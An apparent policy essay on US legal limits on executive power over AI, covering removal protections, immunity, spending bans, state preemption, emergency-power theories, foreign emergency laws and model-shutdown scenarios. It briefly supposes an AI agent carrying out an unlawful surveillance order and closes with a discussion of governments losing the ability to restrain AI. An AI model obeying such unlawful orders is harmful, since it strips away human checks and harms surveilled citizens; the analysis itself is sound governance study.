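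The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect the FTC's members from being dismissed without cause. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as precarious. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a statute against private parties. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model fits that description, so the president would almost certainly have to be able to dismiss the head of an agency with this power at will.

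The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It upheld job protections for the bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition." *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow, because the Court faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case. A new AI regulator would have no comparable history to rely on.

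*Slaughter* left two other questions open. One is whether Congress can protect judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The other is whether it can protect inferior officers, who work under a department head and have limited authority. Congress might try to protect a technical examiner who tests models but cannot order a shutdown. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, predicted "chaos" over these questions.

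The ruling also weakens reforms that depend on an existing commission. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could still review renewals of electricity orders, for example, but the president could probably dismiss members who voted against him. Congress could require a supermajority that included at least one member of the other party. If the president then dismissed the dissenters, the commission could not approve a renewal and the order would lapse. But the same rule could also block an order needed to stop a real attack.

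Federal judges are a safer choice because a president cannot dismiss them. Congress could leave the first decision on a shutdown order to an official who answers to the president and require a judge's approval to extend the order, as in the most constrained version of a shutdown law.

The president's power to dismiss officials also does not entitle him to order them to break the law. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that he can forbid an official to carry out a duty Congress has imposed. He could dismiss an official who refused an illegal order, but the order would still be illegal.

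### Criminal immunity

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), a case about Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors cannot charge a former president for using powers that belong to him alone, such as pardons. For other official acts, he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the work of the executive branch. He has no immunity for private acts, but courts may not examine his motives when deciding whether an act was official.

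If a president ordered the Army to use AI in a way that a statute made criminal, the order would probably count as an official act, and the president would be difficult to prosecute. Presidential immunity for official acts does not extend to the officer who obeyed or to the company that knowingly helped, so they may be more cautious than the president.

Several protections reduce their legal risk. The president can pardon federal crimes before anyone brings charges, and someone who relied on a Justice Department opinion would have a strong defense. Congress can also remove liability later, as it did in 2008 for phone companies that had helped with President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping, which ended dozens of lawsuits. Without a pardon, the next administration could usually bring charges within five years of the crime.

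### Who can enforce a limit

#### Congress's control of money

The Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so a ban on spending for a particular purpose is one of the strongest limits Congress can set. A president who needs the rest of a spending bill may accept a limit that he would veto on its own. Under the Antideficiency Act, federal employees who knowingly and willfully spend money without an appropriation face up to two years in prison, although prosecutors appear never to have used that penalty.

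If a spending ban covered only money "in this Act," the Pentagon could use funds from other laws, such as the roughly $150 billion it received in a 2025 budget law. Violations involving AI are also easy to miss, because an agency can use a model it already has for a new purpose without buying anything. Staff time would still count as spending, but no line in the budget would show the new use.

Sometimes the person harmed can enforce a spending ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court let defendants in medical marijuana cases challenge their prosecutions, because Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state marijuana laws.

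#### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

An inspector general can demand an agency's records and report serious problems to Congress. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some sensitive matters, but the inspector general must then notify congressional committees within 30 days. The president can dismiss inspectors general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Trump dismissed inspectors general without that notice in January 2025, and a federal judge later called the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

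The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. Roberts accepted in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. GAO can audit an AI program and publish an opinion on whether the spending was legal, but it cannot punish anyone. Congress could not give it the power to shut a program down, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

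#### Committees and whistleblowers

The new majorities can subpoena testimony as well as records, as NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reported. If an official refuses, a chamber can refer the case for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but that is slow. A statute lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in court, but not against executive officials who refuse on official grounds. Senators can instead delay the president's nominees until a department answers.

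Committees may learn more from a contractor, which has less basis for claiming presidential confidentiality, but the president can still intervene. In 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of warrantless wiretaps, the Justice Department sued to stop the company from handing them over.

Whistleblowers can tell a congressional committee what to ask for. Federal law protects soldiers, civilian federal employees and many contractor employees who report illegality to Congress or an inspector general. Whistleblowers must send classified information through approved channels, and intelligence contractors have narrower protections. Civilian federal employees who face retaliation usually depend on a board whose members the president can probably now dismiss.

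#### Companies and states

A developer or data supplier can refuse work that a statute forbids, and a court would not enforce a contract requiring that work. The company might still lose other government business. A company that suffers a clear injury can sue quickly, but it may never learn how an agency uses a model on the agency's own computers.

States can sue when a federal action costs them money or interferes with their laws. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation* lists several such suits from October 2026 alone, including one by Virginia and the District of Columbia over a 250-foot arch that Congress had not approved. States can also prosecute people under their own criminal laws, and a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes. Federal officers are immune from state prosecution when federal law authorizes what they did, but that defense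 would be weak if Congress had expressly banned the action.

### What an executive order can do to states

States also regulate AI companies, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order intended to discourage them from doing so. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws.

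The order could not cancel any state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that a president generally cannot override state law without Congress. An agency can sometimes do so by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The order also did not give the Justice Department a new right to sue, so each suit has to rest on a statute or the Constitution (Brennan Center, *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite*, 2025).

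One theory in the order is that some state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. This theory would work against a law that favored a state's own AI companies, but it is weak against most others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law even though it affected farms across the country. Supporters say that 50 sets of rules would be especially hard on small companies. That is a reasonable argument for a national law from Congress, but Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* notes that differences between state laws do not by themselves make them unconstitutional.

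The threat to funding is more serious. The order would deny some states money from a $42.45 billion broadband program. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the government's decisions unusually hard to overturn, and Bullock thinks even a long delay in payment could discourage some states from passing AI laws.

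Colorado narrowed its AI law without having lost in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026. The department's complaint relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and did not mention effects on interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at both sides' request, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. Polis had also criticized the old law, so federal pressure was not the only cause.

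Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, with the Justice Department's support. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by late November Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and that an FTC statement claiming federal law overrides some of them was only a proposal. Congress could override state rules by passing a law, which the order could not do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and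 incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, now wants to let states keep rules that protect people more than the bill would.

### A banned use, ordered anyway

Suppose Congress bars the Pentagon from spending money in fiscal 2028 on AI that rates Americans by how likely they are to join a protest. In May 2028, two months before the first party convention, the president secretly orders an Army intelligence unit to produce such ratings anyway. He says he needs them to protect military bases. A contractor supplies phone and social media data, and the unit uses a model already on its computers.

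The president's legal argument would be weak, because the unit is watching civilians in the United States rather than fighting a campaign. But only a few people would know about the order, including the unit's commander, its lawyer, some analysts, the official who approves payments and the contractor's staff. The model's developer might not find out. If the Justice Department adopted a policy of ignoring the ban as unconstitutional, the attorney general would have to tell Congress within 30 days. An administration that wanted secrecy might avoid that duty by claiming that the ban did not cover the program.

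Each of those people could refuse. The payments official would have a personal reason to, because the law can make such officials repay an illegal payment themselves. That official could also ask GAO for a ruling before paying. The contractor could decline to supply the data. The president could replace anyone who refused, and he would need fewer willing people if an AI agent did the analysts' work and had not been trained to refuse unlawful orders.

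Most people with a rating would never know they had one, so they would struggle to prove an injury. A protester arrested because of a rating would have a better case. The contractor could sue if the Pentagon punished it for refusing. Advocacy groups might have no right to enforce the spending ban. In 2019 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep spending military money on a border wall while a suit continued, because the groups suing might have had no right to enforce the spending limits. An appeals court held in 2020 that the House could sue over the same spending, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after President Biden stopped building the wall.

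Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long each route would take.

| Route | Comparable case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A whistleblower's complaint to Congress | The 2019 complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president | About six weeks to reach the committees |
| A GAO opinion | President Obama's 2014 exchange of five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, which broke a spending limit | Twelve weeks |
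| A company's lawsuit | Anthropic's challenge to its supply-chain designation in California | 17 days to a temporary injunction |
| A lawsuit by people under surveillance | *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), over Army files on civilian protesters | More than two years, and they lost |
| A subpoena to an unwilling official | The House's demand for testimony from Don McGahn, a former White House counsel | More than two years |

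If an analyst complained immediately, the committees might learn of the program before the first convention, but GAO's opinion would probably come afterward. In the prisoner exchange, GAO found that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody faced charges.

Congress could shorten these times by writing enforcement into the ban. It could give GAO continuous access to the Pentagon's records of its AI use, so that investigations would not depend on a whistleblower. It could also let the contractor and anyone with a rating sue for a fixed sum. Some people could not find out that they had a rating, so the law could require the Pentagon to notify them once secrecy was no longer necessary, as federal law already generally requires after a criminal wiretap.

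## Speed against accountability

A cyberattack can cause damage in minutes, while Anthropic needed 17 days to get an injunction against the Pentagon's designation. Any check on an emergency order takes time, and in a real emergency people could die because of the delay. Writers on emergency government have disagreed for more than two centuries about how much accountability a country should give up for speed.

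### Four theories of emergency government

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended giving executive power to one president instead of a council. He argued that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". He thought disagreement was useful in a legislature, where it encourages careful thought, but harmful in the executive, especially in war. He also thought one person was easier to hold responsible, because members of a council can blame each other and the public may never learn who made a bad decision.

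Hamilton's reasoning favors letting one official order the withdrawal of a dangerous AI model without first getting colleagues to agree. But voters can hold that official responsible only if they know about the order. An unpublished letter to one company, or an informal request like the one that limited GPT-5.6, lets an official act as quickly as Hamilton wanted without being accountable to voters.

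Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that law does little to restrain modern presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that Congress and the courts know less than the president in a crisis and act too late to stop him. In their view, politics restrains him more because he needs votes, allies and public trust. He can earn that trust by limiting himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or showing evidence to an independent panel. In an AI emergency, Posner and Vermeule would probably advise Congress to grant broad powers and let the president persuade the public that he was using them well.

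The history of the National Emergencies Act supports much of their argument, since Congress has never overridden a veto to end an emergency. The tariff ruling counts against it, because the Supreme Court struck down one of Trump's most important policies. Public opinion also does little to restrain a president when the order is secret or the company is unpopular, and a second-term president does not face reelection.

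Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, has more faith in legal rules. His *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) responded to the September 11 attacks. He argues that terrorism rarely threatens the survival of an established democracy, so the greater danger is that temporary powers become permanent. Under his plan, the president could act alone for one week, or for up to two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent of the vote, then 70, then 80.

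The rising thresholds would let a smaller and smaller minority end the emergency. Ackerman expects presidents to use their powers more cautiously if they will soon need their opponents' votes. The opposition would also run the oversight committees, which would see all government documents immediately. A legislative inquiry would report within a year of the emergency's end.

Applied to AI, Ackerman's plan would let the president shut down a model at once and ask Congress for support a week later. The plan works less well for a danger that does not fade. A model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is as dangerous in its tenth month as in its first, but by then extending the shutdown would need 80 percent support in Congress. Without it, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to keep the model offline.

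Ackerman accepts that officials might declare more emergencies simply because a system for them exists. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) replied in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposing a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. Vermeule objects in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that a political system too weak to resist a president in a crisis would also be too weak to adopt or enforce Ackerman's rules.

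Oren Gross, another law professor, proposed in 2003 that officials facing a danger the law does not cover should break the law openly and then ask the public to approve. If the public refused, the officials could face legal penalties. Ackerman, who disagrees with Gross, explains that the aim is to avoid precedents that stretch the law and outlast the crisis. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic risked creating such a precedent, because if a court had upheld it, ordinary use of an online service might have counted as an export in later cases. Under Gross's theory, Lutnick would have admitted that no statute fit, issued the order anyway and asked Congress to ratify it.

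This approach works only if officials have something to lose, and a president's immunity and power to pardon subordinates make that doubtful. A company also has little reason to obey an order that the government admits is unlawful. Ackerman objects that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up public fear so they can keep doing it.

### Acting first and answering soon

Most proposals in Congress limit how long the government can act before someone else reviews the decision, but not how quickly it can start. The bills that make emergencies expire, for example, let the president use his powers from the first day. A few proposals would delay the first action, such as Senator Gillibrand's proposed rule that Congress must approve most autonomous weapons before the Pentagon fields them.

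Canada, Britain and American surveillance law also let the government act before anyone reviews its decision.

| Rule | First action | Deadline for outside review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter to one company | Immediate | None | Nobody, unless someone sues |
| ARTICLE ONE Act (proposed) | Immediate | 30 days | Congress |
| Ackerman's plan | Immediate | One or two weeks | The legislature |
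| Canada's Emergencies Act | Immediate | Government must ask for approval within seven sitting days | Both houses of Parliament |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Immediate | Seven days after ministers present the rules | Both houses of Parliament |
| Emergency surveillance orders in the United States | Immediate | Government must apply within seven days | A judge |

#### Canada

Canada passed its *Emergencies Act* in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which had given the cabinet sweeping powers. The new act requires a minister to ask both houses of Parliament, within seven sitting days, to confirm a declaration of emergency. If either house votes no, the emergency ends that day. After Parliament confirms it, 20 members of the House of Commons or 10 senators can still force a vote on ending it. The prime minister has no veto. A public order emergency, the kind Canada declared in 2022,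 expires after 30 days unless the government extends it.

The government first used the Act on February 14, 2022, against protesters opposed to COVID-19 restrictions who had blocked border crossings and filled central Ottawa with trucks. It banned some gatherings and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. Two days later, a minister presented the motion to confirm the emergency, as openparliament.ca records. The House of Commons approved it 185–151 on February 21. The government ended the emergency on February 23, while the Senate was still debating the motion. By then banks had frozen about 280 accounts.

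The Act also requires the government to open an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency's end and to give Parliament the report within 360 days. In February 2023 the judge leading the inquiry, Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal standard.

A Federal Court judge disagreed, ruling in January 2024 that the declaration was unlawful. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in *2026 FCA 6* (2026) because the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws were inadequate. The court also found violations of free expression and of the right against unreasonable searches. The government complained of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight," according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed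 in October 2026 to hear the case. Filings will continue until May 2027, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), so a final ruling will come more than five years after the emergency.

Canada's politicians reviewed the emergency within days, but a majority approved a declaration that two courts later found unlawful. A vote in Congress could likewise show that a president has support without showing that his order is legal. Canada's courts could disagree with the politicians partly because the Canadian Act defines a national emergency, which the American statute does not. Judges in similar legal systems have usually deferred to the government on this question, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026).

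#### Britain

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make emergency regulations if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and the regulations are necessary and urgent. Emergencies include serious damage to human welfare from a disruption of energy or communications, so an attack on the electricity grid could qualify.

The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. Ministers could confiscate an AI developer's servers without compensation, which goes much further than the American powers. But the regulations must be proportionate to the emergency, and they cannot amend the Human Rights Act. Ministers must present them to Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. If Parliament is not due back within five days, it must return early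 to meet within that time. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but Parliament must approve those too.

Britain had never used these powers when COVID-19 arrived, according to the Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute at Cambridge University. Governments had used an earlier law 12 times, most recently in 1974. During the pandemic, ministers relied mostly on a 1984 public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*. A House of Lords committee, which insisted that emergency powers are "lent, not granted", reported that the most significant new rules often took effect without Parliament's prior approval.

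Britain had reasons not to use the 2004 Act. The Solicitors Journal's *Public health emergency powers and the rule of law* reports that an independent commission concluded the Act was unsuitable for most public health emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) still describes the Act's emergency powers as a last resort. But Britain's experience also shows that a carefully limited law can go unused when ministers have other laws with weaker oversight. An American shutdown law could also go unused if export control letters remained available.

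#### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already lets officials act first in an emergency and go to a judge afterward. The attorney general can approve a wiretap if there is no time to get a court order and the facts would justify one. The attorney general must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected except to prevent death or serious injury.

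Attorney General John Ashcroft used this power to sign more than 170 emergency authorizations in the year and a half after the September 11 attacks, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. Congress originally allowed 24 hours to apply to the court, then extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, but its presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 changed substantially after the court examined them. A more serious weakness than the low rejection rate is that judges usually hear only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign.

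A judge would find it easier to hear both sides when reviewing an AI shutdown than when reviewing a secret wiretap, because the developer knows about the order and can answer the government's evidence. The law should also discourage officials from issuing poorly supported orders, just as the rule against using unlawfully collected information discourages unlawful surveillance. It could, for example, require the government to compensate a developer when a judge refuses to extend an order.

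### When emergencies are easy to declare

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared deaths from natural disasters across countries, allowing for the severity of each disaster. They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They also found more damage to human rights in countries where emergencies were easier to declare.

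The first result is surprising, since stronger powers should help a government save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt find it most plausible that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that emergency provisions caused the deaths. The US Constitution also has very few such provisions, and a storm is easier to verify than a dangerous AI model. The study still weakens the claim that more executive power reliably produces a better emergency response.

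### Two scenarios

The two scenarios below compare current law with two possible reforms. The first reform would end any order withdrawing a model after 30 days unless Congress approves it, even if the order relies on export controls. The second is the constrained shutdown law outlined earlier, which would allow 72 hours for a first independent test and require a judge's approval to continue an order past day 15.

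#### A model that helps attack power grids

On March 6, 2028, foreign hackers use an American AI model to break into the control systems of several electric utilities, and two cities lose power. The developer sells the model as a cloud service and cannot tell the hackers from its other customers.

| Date | Present law | 30-day expiry | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Commerce sends a letter and the model goes offline | Same | The government orders a shutdown and gives the developer its evidence |
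| March 9 | No review | No review | The first test confirms the danger |
| March 21 | No review | No review | A judge hears both sides and extends the order |
| April 5 | The order continues | Congress approves the order or it ends | The order continues until its new end date |

The model goes offline on March 6 in all three columns, because neither reform delays the first order.

The differences appear once the model is offline. Under present law, officials could keep it offline after the developer had fixed it, or until the developer agreed to unrelated demands. The expiry rule would prevent that, but a hostile majority in one chamber could let a justified order lapse. A judge would be less likely than legislators to act for partisan reasons but might misunderstand the technical evidence.

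#### A false alarm before an election

On October 17, 2028, three weeks before the presidential election, the government orders a developer to withdraw its most popular model. Officials claim that the model helps people build cyberweapons. The developer's chief executive has been criticizing the president's party, and competing models can do everything the withdrawn model can.

| Date | Present law | 30-day expiry | Court review |
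|---|---|---|---|
| October 17 | The model goes offline | The model goes offline | The model goes offline |
| October 20 | Offline | Offline | The first test finds no special danger, and the model returns |
| November 7, Election Day | Probably still offline | Still offline | Online |
| November 16 | Offline until officials relent or a court rules | The order ends unless Congress approves it | Online |

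The 30-day rule does not protect the developer, because the 30 days end nine days after the election. Congress could vote to end the order sooner, but the president could veto that resolution. Under present law, the developer might get an injunction before Election Day if a court moved as quickly as one did for Anthropic in March 2026. The limits on judicial review of export controls make that less likely.

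Even the shutdown law has a gap just before an election. If the government issued its order on November 4, the Saturday before the election, the 72 hours would run until Election Day. The law could require a judge to hear a challenge within 24 hours during the last weeks of a campaign, but the judge would then have little independent evidence. Voters might not be able to hold the government accountable either, because they could not know whether the alarm was false until after they had voted.

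### When delay costs more than abuse

A simple calculation shows why the first action and later review call for different rules. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model online, and *A* the daily cost of withdrawing a safe one. If officials must wait for approval, each day of delay has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. If the approval process stops all unjustified orders, each day also avoids an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Waiting is therefore worse whenever

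*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *A*.

Suppose one alarm in ten is real and a wrongful shutdown costs $50 million a day. Waiting for approval is worse if a real danger would cause more than $450 million of damage a day. The table extends the example to later review. It assumes that a judge ends every wrongful order on day 15 instead of letting it last until day 90, but also mistakenly ends 5 percent of justified orders, which takes 10 days to correct. **All the numbers are illustrative.**

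| Expected cost or saving per alarm | Danger of $1 billion a day | Danger of $100 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting one day before acting | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Saving from waiting one day before acting | $45 million | $45 million |
| Saving from review on day 15 instead of day 90 | About $3.4 billion | About $3.4 billion |
| Cost of a judge's mistakes on day 15 | $50 million | $5 billion |

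In both columns, the government should act before getting approval. Review on day 15 is clearly worthwhile for the smaller danger but not for the larger one, where the judge's rare mistakes cost more than the abuse that review prevents. Review would be worthwhile there too if a higher court could restore a justified order within one day instead of 10, because the expected cost of mistakes would fall to $500 million.

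The calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as an unfair election. It also treats *p* as fixed, although officials who expect no review may raise more false alarms. Both omissions make review look less valuable than it is. On the other hand, no dollar figure adequately measures a danger that could kill millions of people or be irreversible.

### Governments that cannot act at all

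Some researchers worry less about presidents having too much power over AI than about governments having too little. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

His main concern is that some losses of control are almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, which a government can find and monitor, but running the finished model may take only a few. Once someone publishes a dangerous model's weights, thousands of people can copy them. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites, so people might eventually be able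 to train dangerous models on computers that nobody monitors.

Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political power and use it to resist restrictions. This is a particular problem for a rule that ends a shutdown unless Congress approves it, because a developer would only have to persuade one chamber not to vote. Courts are harder to lobby, although a wealthy company can hire better experts and lawyers than a government agency.

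Limits on executive action would therefore protect some developers that deserve to lose. A judge might let a shutdown order expire just before a developer published a dangerous model's weights. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the developer restore customers' access when an order ended, but requiring it to wait for a short appeal before releasing the weights.

Most of Barnett's proposals do not require unreviewed presidential power. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and negotiate with other countries. Congress could enact the domestic measures through ordinary laws, with hearings and appeals. These measures would also give judges better evidence in an emergency.

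Barnett warns that nobody may recognize the point of no return until it has passed, so he wants governments to act early. Acting early conflicts with laws that require proof of an existing danger. But a precaution that may have to last for years does not fit an emergency power, which should be temporary. The conflict is hardest to resolve if Congress refuses to pass any AI law, because a president who thinks the danger is growing would then have only the older powers.
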